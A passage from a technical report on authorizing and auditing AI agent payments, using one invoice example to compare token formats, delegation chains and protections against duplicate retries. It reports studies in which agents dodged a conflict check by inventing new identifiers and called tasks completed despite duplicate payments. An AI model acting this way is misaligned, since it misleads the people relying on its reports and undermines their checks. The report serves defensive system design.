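Here *P* is the approved policy, *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects those credentials and rules permit. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example by turning an email address into "Alice". ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows, and ⊆ means "is a subset of".

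When a limit depends on earlier actions, the sets contain whole histories instead of single actions. Dana's policy allows the agent to pay $500 to the account ending 4821 once before the deadline, or to pay nothing. A general payment token allows both, but it also allows a payment of $5,000, a payment to another account and two payments of $500, so the condition fails. A system that blocked every payment would satisfy the condition but leave the invoice unpaid.

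The condition doesn't guarantee that the policy expresses what Dana wanted. Zhou and Zhang treat ensuring that as a separate obligation. The condition also depends on α translating payments correctly. If the company's directory lists the wrong account for Harbor Paper, the software may translate a payment to that account into "paid Harbor Paper" and allow it.

Software can check the condition automatically only if the policy and tool descriptions are in a suitably restricted formal language, the translation doesn't miss any possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest, as a direction for design, writing "effect contracts" that list what each tool may read, send and change. A contract that omitted an effect could let an unauthorized action pass.

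### Published formats

Companies could store or transmit parts of Dana's record in several published formats, but these differ greatly in status. Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote Rich Authorization Requests for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. After public review, the document became a Proposed Standard, RFC 9396, in May 2023. AP2 is at version 0.2, and work on its specification continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards.

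Nelson's format is an Internet-Draft, as are several others discussed here. Anyone can submit one, and an individual draft is its author's proposal, without IETF endorsement. It expires after six months unless the author replaces it. Version 10 of Nelson's draft, from June 2026, is still active but expires on 15 December.

With Rich Authorization Requests, a program that wants to make a payment sends the details to an authorization server. The server shows them to the user and, if the user consents, issues a token tied to those details. The payment service checks the payment against the details, which it can read in the token or get from the server. One example permits a transfer of €123.50 to a specific account of "Merchant A".

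The standard leaves much of the content to the organisations that use it. Each payment API defines its own fields, and each deployment decides how to show them to the user. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to tell whether one request asks for more than another, because permission to "write" may include permission to "read" in one API but not in another. Zehavi (2026) adds in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the standard has no metadata describing each type of request, so organisations have to agree on those details privately. Zehavi's Internet-Draft would let programs look them up.

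The server can also issue a token with the same kind of payment details under a standing policy, without asking anyone. The details therefore show that the payment was authorized, but not that a person approved it, so an auditor also needs the server's record of Dana's consent.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls its approvals mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent pays and to whom, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either kind can be closed, meaning it covers one final purchase, or open, meaning it sets conditions that a later purchase must meet. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. A user who won't be present approves open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed ones with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the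 closed mandates against the user's conditions. Older articles may refer to "intent" and "cart" mandates, which version 0.2 dropped, according to documentation from the software vendor FARIGATE.

A closed payment mandate contains a hash of the purchase details, which the merchant has signed, so nobody can reuse the mandate for something else. This would work for Dana's invoice only if the supplier signed the purchase details. An online shop might do that, but many suppliers probably don't.

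AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the user has to approve on a screen that no model controls. The signature on the mandate may not be the user's, however. In one arrangement, the company that provides the agent runs the screen and signs with its own key, so the merchant has to trust that company's claim that the user agreed. In another, the user signs with a credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts. The user's signature is better evidence if the dispute is between the user and the agent's provider.

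The documentation is also inconsistent about whether payment limits are in cents or dollars. It defines them as whole numbers of cents, and one example follows this definition by giving 20000 as the limit for a $199 purchase. Another example gives a limit of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If two companies followed different examples, one could read Dana's limit of 500 as $500 and the other as $5. Anyone who builds on version 0.2 should settle the unit first.

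AP2 recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates, but it doesn't specify how to revoke one, how long companies must keep mandates or how to retrieve them in a dispute. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is developing a framework for sharing this information.

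Nelson designed the delegation receipt for users who don't want to rely on the company that runs the agent. The user signs the receipt, which goes into the log before the agent starts, so the company can't later change the agent's instructions without leaving evidence. The receipt has to list permitted actions in a machine-readable form, and the software refuses anything not on the list. Each entry consists of an operation and a resource, which suits "read this file" better than "pay $500 to this account". The signature proves only that someone used a particular key, so another record has to link that key to Dana.

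Set against Dana's record, the three formats compare as follows:

| Field | Rich Authorization Requests | AP2 payment mandate | Nelson's delegation receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | User's ID appears in the example token | Signature from the user's credential or the agent's provider | User's key and signature, required |
| Payee and amount | Each API decides | Required in a closed mandate | No required fields of their own |
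| Agent | The program that requests the token | Agent's key, required in an open mandate | Hash of its instructions, required |
| Start and end | Token expiry; further limits possible | Optional | Both required |
| Use limit | No common field | One purchase per closed mandate; optional rules for repeats | No required field |
| Approver's authority | User's role for the account appears in the example | No standard field | Optional hash of the user's roles and permissions |
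| What the approver saw | Each deployment decides | The screen must display the mandate's content | No required field |

Another individual IETF draft, draft-schrock-ep-authorization-receipts, is closer to Dana's situation. It is for organisations whose staff approve specific actions by agents. Each approval has a validity period and works only once. Whoever starts an action can't also approve it, which would stop the agent from approving its own payment. The author checked these rules with formal models, which supports the design but doesn't show that any particular company's software follows it. Version 06 dates from July 2026.

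*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) focuses on enforcement. A signed policy sets the agent's limits at the start of a session, and each handover to another agent can only narrow them. A checkpoint outside the agent produces a signed receipt when it decides on an action. These receipts could show that a payment fell within the session's policy. However, the abstract doesn't mention a person who approves individual actions, so Dana's decision might need a separate record. The draft expired in October 2026, and the IETF has archived it.

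*External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026) sets out a test for whether an approval controls the action, but offers no record format. A signed record can prove that a decision came before the payment but not that the payment depended on it, because the software making the payment may have been able to approve the payment itself or bypass the check. Under B.'s test, permission has to come from outside that software, and a refusal, a timeout or a missing answer must block the action. A company would fail the test if its harness could change Dana's answer from "no" to "yes", or if payments went through whenever the approval service was down. The draft expired on 17 November 2026.

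## Calls between models: passing approval down a chain

Dana's approval record names only the accounts-payable agent, not the second model that the agent calls to look up the supplier's account in a bank register. The second model is also an agent because it chooses its own tool calls. The sequence from Dana through the company and the two agents is a delegation chain.

Dana's approval shouldn't pass down the chain unchanged, because the checking agent only has to read one entry in a register and doesn't need any power to pay. An auditor still needs a link from that lookup to her decision. Surapani and colleagues call the usual failure "authority drift", in which, by the time a request reaches the last service, the permission behind it has become broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the one the person gave.

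### Three ways to hand over work

The easiest design is for the accounts-payable agent to share its credential with the checking agent, which can then do everything the accounts-payable agent can, including paying invoices. The two agents are then indistinguishable in the register, so if the checking agent misuses the credential, the log will list the accounts-payable agent instead.

The checking agent could instead use its own credential. The register's log then records the right program, and the checking agent can't pay anyone. But the credential has to work for every customer the agent serves, so it grants far more access than one lookup needs, and it doesn't identify Dana. It also recreates Hardy's confused deputy, because anyone who can send the checking agent a request can use its wide access.

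In the third design, the checking agent receives a token that is valid only for this task, permits one narrow operation, and names Dana and both agents. Security engineers call this narrowing of permissions "attenuation".

| Design | What the bank register sees | What the checking agent can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credential | The accounts-payable agent | Anything the accounts-payable agent can | Nobody can tell which agent acted |
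| Its own credential | The checking agent | Look up any account, for any customer | Nothing links the lookup to Dana |
| Narrower token naming both | Dana and both agents | Look up what the token permits | Everyone has to trust and understand the token |

South and colleagues proposed the third design for AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). The design links users, agents and permissions through existing identity protocols. According to Surapani and colleagues, South's group wanted every delegation to be authenticated, authorized and auditable. South's group also wanted software to translate permissions stated in ordinary language into access rules that someone can review. The standard for exchanging tokens was five years old by then.

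### Exchanging one token for another

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defined a way for a program to trade a token it has received for one that suits its next call. The IETF published it as RFC 8693 in January 2020. For the bank lookup, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The accounts-payable agent calls the checking agent and presents a token that has Dana as its subject.
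2. The checking agent sends this token to an authorization server, together with a token that identifies itself. It says that it wants to call the bank register and read an account entry.
3. The server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token.
4. The checking agent presents the new token to the register.

The main contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
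  "aud": "https://bank-register.example",
  "scope": "account.read",
  "exp": 1796224800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "accounts-payable-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Here "sub" is the person on whose behalf the request is made, "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "exp" is when the token expires, 10:20 on Wednesday in New York, written in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer "act" entry, short for "actor", names the agent now acting, and the one nested inside it names the agent that acted earlier. If a third agent exchanged this token, the new token would have that agent's entry outside the other two.

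If the checking agent left out the token that identifies itself, the server could issue only an impersonation token, with Dana as the subject and no actor. The register couldn't distinguish the agent from Dana, so this token would be a poor choice for a company that expects an audit. Jones and colleagues do treat impersonation as legitimate in some settings, and a server can limit such a token by scope, by time or to a single use. Even when the server has both tokens, it may omit the actor, so a company has to configure it to include one.

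Dana's name in the token shows that the request comes on her behalf, but not that she approved it. The chain also doesn't show what each agent passed to the next, because an "act" entry contains only facts that identify the actor. An expiry date inside one would have no meaning. A company that wants to connect the lookup to Dana's decision could add her approval record's number as an extra field, but the register and the auditor would both have to be able to interpret it.

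The nested entries also matter less than they appear to, because Jones and colleagues make earlier actors "informational only". A service must decide whether to allow a request based on the token's main fields and the current actor. If the company discovers that someone has taken over the accounts-payable agent, the register can't refuse the checking agent's token for listing the compromised agent further down. Instead, the authorization server has to stop issuing tokens to anyone the compromised agent calls. The "may_act" field helps by specifying in advance who may act for a token's subject. If Dana's token named only the accounts-payable agent, the server could refuse an exchange by any other agent.

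The standard also lets each deployment decide whether to narrow the new token's permissions. The checking agent may ask for less than the original token allowed, and a well-configured server will grant no more than the task needs. The original token stays valid after the exchange unless it was single-use. If Dana withdraws her approval and the server revokes the original token, the new one may keep working until it expires, unless somebody has built a way to pass the revocation along. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and one token in the standard's examples lasts a minute.

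### Narrowing a permission without asking the issuer

Token exchange needs a working authorization server at every handover. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues introduced an alternative called the macaroon, a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the key from the code.

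Suppose the bank register issues the accounts-payable agent a macaroon for reading any entry. The register has a secret key *K*, gives the macaroon an identifier *id*, and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

The agent receives *id* and *s*₀. Before it calls the checking agent, it adds the restriction *c*₁, "only the account ending 4821", by using *s*₀ as the key for the next code. It then adds *c*₂, "only before 10:20 on Wednesday", in the same way:

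*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

It passes on *id*, both restrictions and *s*₂, but keeps *s*₀ and *s*₁ to itself. The register has *K*, so it can repeat the whole calculation, compare the result with *s*₂ and check that the request meets both restrictions. The checking agent could add a third restriction before passing the macaroon on. It couldn't remove the time limit, because it would need *s*₁, which it can't compute from *s*₂.

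A macaroon therefore guarantees the narrowing that token exchange leaves optional. It is weaker at recording who did what, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it, and the codes don't show who added which restriction. The accounts-payable agent also still has its own, broader version. Surapani and colleagues add that a restriction works only if the service that checks it can interpret it. The register can enforce an account number and a time, but a service that has never seen the invoice can't enforce "only for invoice INV-2087".

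A person or program also has to choose the restrictions. In several of the research systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, software selects the permissions that seem to match the task description, and this step may depend on a model. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening a permission, but it doesn't correct one that the model made too broad at the start.

Newer proposals try to combine naming the parties in a chain with narrowing the permissions passed along it. Surapani and colleagues describe the Agent Identity Protocol, which builds a chain of signed tokens for MCP and A2A calls, where each step carries a smaller permission and evidence of where it came from. They regard it as an early design that depends on tool servers adopting it and on a shared vocabulary for describing tasks.

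### What the standards bodies have settled

The transaction token is the closest thing the IETF has to a finished standard for passing this information along. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a short-lived signed token that travels with a request through all the services inside one organisation. In the paper's example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares. The token records the order, the customer, the program that requested the token and a unique transaction number, and it expires after six minutes. Each service checks the signature and passes the token on unmodified.

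For Dana's payment, such a token could contain the invoice, payee, account and amount. If a service changed the account number partway, the payment would no longer match the token. But this protects the details only once the token exists. If the model substituted an old account number before the harness requested the token, every later service would check the payment against the wrong account.

Unlike plain token exchange, the draft requires attenuation. The service that issues transaction tokens must not grant more than the original token allowed, and it must refuse if it can't determine what that was. A replacement token may permit less, but not more. The rules on time are looser, because a transaction token may outlast the credential used to get it. One obtained at 16:58 on Friday could still work at 17:03. To enforce Dana's deadline, the company would have to set a stricter rule or have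 the payment service check the deadline separately.

Dana's name in such a token doesn't prove that she knew about the transaction, because Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow an internal program to start one on a user's behalf when a timer goes off, with that user as the token's subject. Services must not store complete tokens in their logs, because somebody could copy and reuse them. They may store a hash of the token, or its contents without the signature. The hash is more useful in a dispute, since an auditor can match it against the issuer's own records, whereas anyone with write access to the log could have edited the bare contents.

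A transaction token is valid only inside the organisation that issued it. If another company runs the bank register, the token isn't valid there, and the draft refers developers to a separate draft on chaining identity across domains. By late August, the working group had reached consensus on transaction tokens and was preparing the paperwork for the body that approves IETF standards, with a target submission date of December 2026.

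Work aimed at AI agents is much less settled. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) proposed that an application should name the agent when it asks the user for consent, so that Dana would agree to this agent acting for her and not just to some software. They last revised the draft in August 2025, and the IETF lists it as no longer active. Raut's individual draft, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), would add agents to transaction tokens through the existing "act" field. It was due to expire on 23 November. The broadest effort, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, has more backing. The IETF's working group on identity for software services adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. The July version, which the IETF still hosts, explains how to apply existing protocols to agents and defines no new ones.

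Several papers propose repairs to the "act" chain itself. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that current standards offer no consistent way to show who acts for whom. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to disclose or verify the chain, from listing every actor to naming only the current one. A company might want the shorter versions because a full chain reveals its suppliers and agents to outside services.

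At the IETF OAuth group's meeting on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher, a co-author of the transaction token draft, counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation (*Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). He thought that agents need something more capable than the "sub" and "act" fields. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem. Kasselman distinguished repairing existing systems, which could help soon, from replacing the infrastructure, which might take nearly a decade. A company that deploys agents now will probably have to combine token exchange with its own approval records.

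MCP and A2A don't fill the gap. Zhou and Zhang say that authorization in both covers the identity of the endpoints and broad categories of permission, whereas research systems tie authority to a particular operation. The June 2025 version of the MCP specification barred servers from passing a client's token on to another service. A server therefore has to obtain its own token, which might not identify the person at the start of the chain.

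### When narrow permissions add up

A task can exceed its limit even when permissions are narrowed perfectly at each step. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Neither exceeds its permission, but the user may end up with two items. Every token in this chain could be genuine and no broader than the one before it. Attenuation compares each agent's limit with the limit above it, but doesn't limit the total across agents, which is what the user cares about.

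One option is to divide the limit in advance. With a budget of $10,000, the first agent could give the other two agents $5,000 each, and they would never need to consult each other. But one might run out while the other still had money left, and a single item, such as one payment to Harbor Paper, can't be split.

The agents could also consult a shared record of how much remains. Zhou and Zhang describe checking the record and reserving an item in one indivisible step, which prevents both agents from reading "one left" before either has bought anything and then both buying. If at least one item remains, the software that keeps the record subtracts it and records a reservation for the requesting agent. Otherwise, it refuses the request. When both agents request the last item, the software reserves it for the one whose request it processes first and refuses the other.

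From then on, the record has to keep three quantities in balance:

limit = remaining + reserved + used

When the shop confirms the purchase, the item moves from reserved to used. If the purchase definitely failed, the item goes back to remaining. If nobody knows whether it went through, the item has to stay reserved, because the agent may already have bought it. Dana's limit of one completed payment would work the same way. The first agent to start paying invoice INV-2087 would hold the only reservation.

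If an agent crashes after reserving the item, no one else can buy it. The company could release reservations after ten minutes, but that is safe only if the crashed agent never sent its order. Zhou and Zhang point out that databases have handled such cases for decades, but with methods that assume a program will repeat the same request with the same identifier. After a timeout, a model may instead split the order or switch to another shop, and the software then can't match the new attempt to the old reservation.

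The shared record also makes macaroons less attractive, because the service has to look up the shared count before it accepts a macaroon with a restriction such as "use once". Copying a macaroon also copies the restriction, so two agents with copies would each appear to have one use.

### When a refusal strands someone

Withdrawing authority becomes harder as the chain branches. Several tasks may share the checking agent, so cutting off its access because Dana cancelled one payment could interrupt her colleagues' work. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, revokes a single link between two principals and keeps the shared agent's access as long as another valid chain leads to it.

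Stopping at the right moment can also harm the person at the top of the chain. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives an invented example. A user asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment and lets it pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and send only the documents that the application requires. The assistant pays the deposit first because that takes the apartment off the market, but the user loses the deposit if the application isn't completed. The assistant then passes the paperwork to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this exceeds the user's permission and stops the whole process.

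By the usual standards the monitor worked, because it prevented an improper disclosure and logged the event. The user, however, has lost the deposit, has no apartment and receives a generic error message. Someone applying without an agent might have lost the deposit too, but Bhatia and Neuman argue that this person could have negotiated with the agency, complained to a manager or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. The monitor blocked the disclosure without letting the user decide.

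Bhatia and Neuman's most practical proposal is that the system should ask the user before stopping if stopping would cause an irreversible loss. It should show a short summary of what is complete, what it has undone, what is still pending and what it can't undo. An audit log is not a substitute, because it is written for investigators who may read it months later. The summary requires a user who is awake and reachable, and they have no solution for when the user isn't. Asking too often is also a problem, since people who see many warnings tend to click through them.

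Bhatia and Neuman also propose that the issuer write a compensating action, such as cancelling a reservation, into each token when creating it, so that any agent with the power to incur a cost also has instructions for reversing it. Database designers have long paired each step of a long process with an action of this kind, which runs if a later step fails. They call the pattern a saga. Existing agent systems keep these actions in the plan of the agent that started the work, but the letting agency's agent receives a token and never sees that plan.

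No leading token format, including macaroons, has a place for this. A service can check a macaroon without contacting anyone, which is normally an advantage, but it leaves no central point that can tell every agent in a branching chain to start undoing its work. The remedy is also a new permission that needs its own scope and use limit, because an agent that can cancel a charge can cancel it at the wrong time. And if the assistant issued the token but the agency's agent caused the failure, nobody has settled who is legally responsible for carrying out the remedy.

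In the apartment case, a compensating action wouldn't bring back the deposit. The assistant might have saved it by getting the agency's complete list of required documents before paying and making the deposit conditional on that list. The agency might not have agreed, but if it had and its agent later asked for more documents, the user would have had grounds to demand the money back.

Bhatia and Neuman worry that if an agent can easily reverse most mistakes, its developers will have less reason to prevent them and may let it guess more often. They present this effect as a hypothesis and have not measured it. They propose permanently recording every reversal against the agent that caused it, much as aviation records near misses.

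The first agent might also send an estimate of how sure it is with the request, such as a 93% chance that a payment matches what Dana wanted. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a bare score is worse than none once it reaches another company, because the receiving agent can't see the conversation behind it and may treat it as a fact. They think the sender should include evidence with the score or leave the score out. But evidence detailed enough to check could reveal Dana's private messages, and they don't know whether anyone can compress it enough to prevent that and still keep it useful.

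## Experiments on retries: one approval, several executions

When the payment service doesn't reply to the agent's request, the harness has to decide whether to send it again. Programmers faced this decision long before AI agents. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) described a way for a program on one computer to run a procedure on another as though it were local. The first design issue it listed was what a call means when a machine or the network fails. A remote procedure can finish even though the calling program never receives the reply.

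After a timeout, the request may have been lost, the reply may have been lost, or the request may still be in transit and lead to a payment later. A retry is safe only if the request was lost. Otherwise, it can pay Harbor Paper twice.

### How single-use tokens allow two payments

An obvious precaution is to give the agent a token that works only once. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, use a $500 transfer to show why this isn't enough. With Dana's invoice, it would go wrong as follows:

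1. Dana approves the payment, and the issuer creates single-use token A.
2. The harness sends the payment request with token A. The service pays and marks the token as used, but its reply never arrives.
3. The agent sees a timeout and asks for permission to make the payment.
4. The issuer finds Dana's approval on file and creates token B.
5. The service has never seen token B, so it accepts it and pays another $500.

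Each token worked exactly once, so a log of token checks would show nothing wrong. Dana meant the limit to apply to the payment, but it applied to each token. Xu and colleagues call this failure "semantic replay", in which an authorization is used more times than its limit allows, even if every token is new.

### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents make the second request. They tested 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, messages and changes to credentials, under every combination of four kinds of uncertain outcome, three model families and three random seeds. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of the 10,152 runs, or 39.8%.

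| Uncertain outcome | Runs in which the agent proposed the action again |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The overall rate ranged from 36% to 44% across the model families, so one unusual family doesn't explain it. But every run contained an uncertain outcome, whereas most real calls get a clear reply. If a company makes 10,000 payments a month and one in a thousand times out, the table's rate for timeouts implies about five repeated requests a month.

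A repeated request doesn't always result in a repeated payment. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counted completed duplicates in 25,930 runs of nine models on six simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked whether the first attempt had succeeded before retrying. This is compatible with the 58% in the table, which counts proposals whether or not they were carried out. Li's instructions also asked for every action to happen exactly once, which made the models more careful.

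Checking first didn't help when the original request was still in transit. The agent found no payment and sent a second request, and then the first one went through as well. The same six models produced duplicates in 56% of these runs, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%. In that case the agent saw no error, so it had no reason to check.

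Li proves that checking can't solve the problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within an hour if its first request is lost. To do this, it must send a second request within that hour. If the first request is instead delayed by more than an hour, the agent sees the same evidence during that hour, so it also sends the second request, and both payments go through.

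Waiting works well if the delay is short and known. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84%, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

Agents sometimes duplicated fewer actions when they couldn't look up the result. The strongest models duplicated 13% of actions on services without a lookup, compared with 28% to 31% on services with one. They asked a human operator in 87% of cases where they had no lookup. When a lookup was available, they trusted its answer, even though it couldn't include requests still in transit.

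Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, found that software that checks the outside system before allowing a retry substantially reduces duplicates. Retrying blindly is clearly worse. In Li's tests, network code that repeated requests automatically cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%, because it acted before the model could check. But telling a model that software will check can make the model less careful. When GPT-6 Sol was told that Li's software would check before any identical retry, it asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate for requests in transit rose from 50% to 71%.

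A company also can't count on a model to behave the same way each time. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave agents write operations that returned an error without showing whether they had taken effect. One model that met the same fault twice checked before one retry but not before the other.

The agent probably wouldn't tell Dana about a duplicate. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one.

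### Counting uses of the approval

Xu and colleagues built a system called CapLease that attaches the use limit to the approval instead of the token. It identifies an approval by three things:

α = (σ, *e*, *b*)

Here σ is the action, including the user, the operation, all its arguments and the resource it affects. The confirmation event *e* is Dana's click at 10:14 on Wednesday, and *b* is the use limit, which for her invoice is 1. The database allows only one record for each pair of σ and *e*. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record, and so does another agent or a new session. If Dana later wants to repeat the payment, she has to confirm it again, which creates a new *e*.

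Each permitted use passes through three states:

- **Issued:** the use is available, and no agent has started it.
- **Prepared:** an agent has claimed the use, and the database has created an idempotency key for it. This happens before the request goes out.
- **Committed:** the payment service has returned a receipt containing the same key, and the database has checked it.

The change from Issued to Prepared is indivisible, like a reservation against a shared limit, so only one copy of the agent can make it. If the service's reply is lost, the use stays Prepared. The harness can resume it with the same key but can't claim another use.

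Together, these rules give the following bound:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ limit

"Issues" is the number of uses the database makes available, "admissions" is the number agents have claimed, and "effects" is the number of completed payments. The single record keeps issues within the limit, and the indivisible step allows at most one admission for each issued use. The idempotency key ensures that repeated attempts at one admission produce at most one payment. That guarantee depends on the payment service, which Dana's company doesn't control.

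In 12,000 tests, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software at twelve different points. They found no excess admissions, and no duplicate effects when the service honoured the key. With limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10, legitimate requests could always use the full limit, so the system wasn't safe just because it refused everything. The database steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

### Comparing nine systems

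Xu and colleagues then ran nine systems on 282 workflows that contained four kinds of failure. The table shows the share of each kind of failure that each system let through.

| System | Unauthorized first action | Arguments changed after approval | New token for a used approval | Same token or grant used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
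| Use counting only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent applies written rules to tool calls, PACT tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks authority just before an action. All three were designed to stop improper actions, not to count proper ones, so the 100% figures show the limits of their scope. SUDP comes closer to preventing repeat executions because it ties a single-use grant to one exact operation. But it will issue a second grant for the same approval, which is how Dana's invoice gets paid twice.

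The last row may be the most useful result for a company. The server ledger uses the same database, states and checks as CapLease, but it keeps the approval details on a server and gives the agent only a reference to them. It matched CapLease in every replay test, so the protection comes from the lasting record of use. A company that already has an approval database could therefore add these checks without adopting a new kind of token.

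Because the workflows were scripted, the results of 0 and 100 mainly show whether a design contains the relevant check and don't measure how often each failure would occur in practice.

The guarantees also depend on inputs that CapLease has to trust. When the service ignored idempotency keys, duplicates reappeared, even though the database still admitted only one use. Wrong labels did more widespread damage. When the researchers marked tools that change things as read-only, the authority check let them through, and 9,302 of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action. Treating outside text as having the user's authority made 9,020 cases unsafe. Signing the labels wouldn't help, since a signature can prove who wrote a label but not that it is true.

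### What an idempotency key needs

A service that supports idempotency keys stores each request's key and result. If a later request has the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. This works even if the original request is still in transit, because the service makes the payment when the first copy arrives and returns the stored result for the other. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, so it returns an error if a known key arrives with different payment details.

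Keys were the most effective remedy in Li's experiments. At first, only two of the eleven write operations that needed a key accepted one. When Li let all eleven accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of requests still in transit, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. *UndoBench* (2026) reports a similar gain from adding duplicate detection to the services in all 12 of its test workflows. Recovery after a fault rose from about 33% to 97%, or 741 of 762 cases. In most of the other 21 cases, the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

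A key protects Dana only if the service stores it for long enough. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business tools, sets a default of 24 hours. Dana's approval lasts almost 55 hours, from Wednesday morning to Friday at 17:00. If the request times out on Wednesday and the harness resumes on Friday, the service may no longer have the key and may treat the retry as a new payment. The company should find out how long the service stores keys and stop automatic retries before that period ends.

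The service also has to save the key and the effect together. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a study of software that decides on agents' requests and logs each decision, found by reading the code that the software stored the decision first and marked the key as complete in a separate step. If an error occurred between the two steps, the key became available again, and a retry could record one call twice. This error occurred once in the study's tests, but no client retried at that moment. Saving the decision and the key's status in one database transaction would fix this. A payment service with the same flaw could pay twice even if both requests had the same key.

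### Who should create the key

If the software calculates the key by hashing the whole request, the key stays the same when network code repeats an identical message. But if a model words the payment reference differently after the timeout, the hash changes, just as it would in an approval record. The service then receives a new key and pays again.

Hashing only selected fields, as *Agent-First Tool API* does, avoids the problem with the reference, but the developer has to choose the fields carefully. If the key used only the account and the amount, the service would treat a second genuine $500 invoice from Harbor Paper as a duplicate and leave it unpaid. Xu and colleagues wrote separate rules for recognising each tool's equivalent requests and tested them on 324 equivalent pairs and 324 pairs with different effects. The share of equivalent requests that went unrecognised fell from 13.9%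 to 0.9%, and the rules never matched a pair with different effects.

Letting the model choose the key is riskier. In a small pilot with gpt-oss-20b, *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) found three cases where the software reported a conflict because the model was repeating completed work. Each time, the model got around the conflict by using a new identifier. Li saw the agent make up a new key in two retries, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced duplicates.

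Models can also use the wrong key when they have been given the right one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and the rules for using it, and the model retried correctly in all 40 cases. When they added a line labeled "Candidate recovery key" with an invalid key, it retried correctly in only 10 of 40. It used the wrong key in 11 and left the other 19 unresolved. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right every time, so a better model may avoid this mistake. Still, a company has little reason to let a model choose the key when ordinary code can do it.

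The safest source is the approval record. CapLease calculates the key as

*k* = *H*(ν ‖ *j* ‖ tool)

where *H* is a hash function, ν is the record's number, *j* says which permitted use this is, and ‖ means that the software joins the values together. The model's wording doesn't enter the calculation. Li similarly recommends that the harness fix one key for each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry.

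The harness must not give the key to a request that differs from the approval. If the model substitutes an old account number, the harness should refuse the request, because Dana didn't approve that account. Creating a new key for the request would be worse than reusing the existing one, since the service could then pay both accounts.

### Saving the record before sending the request

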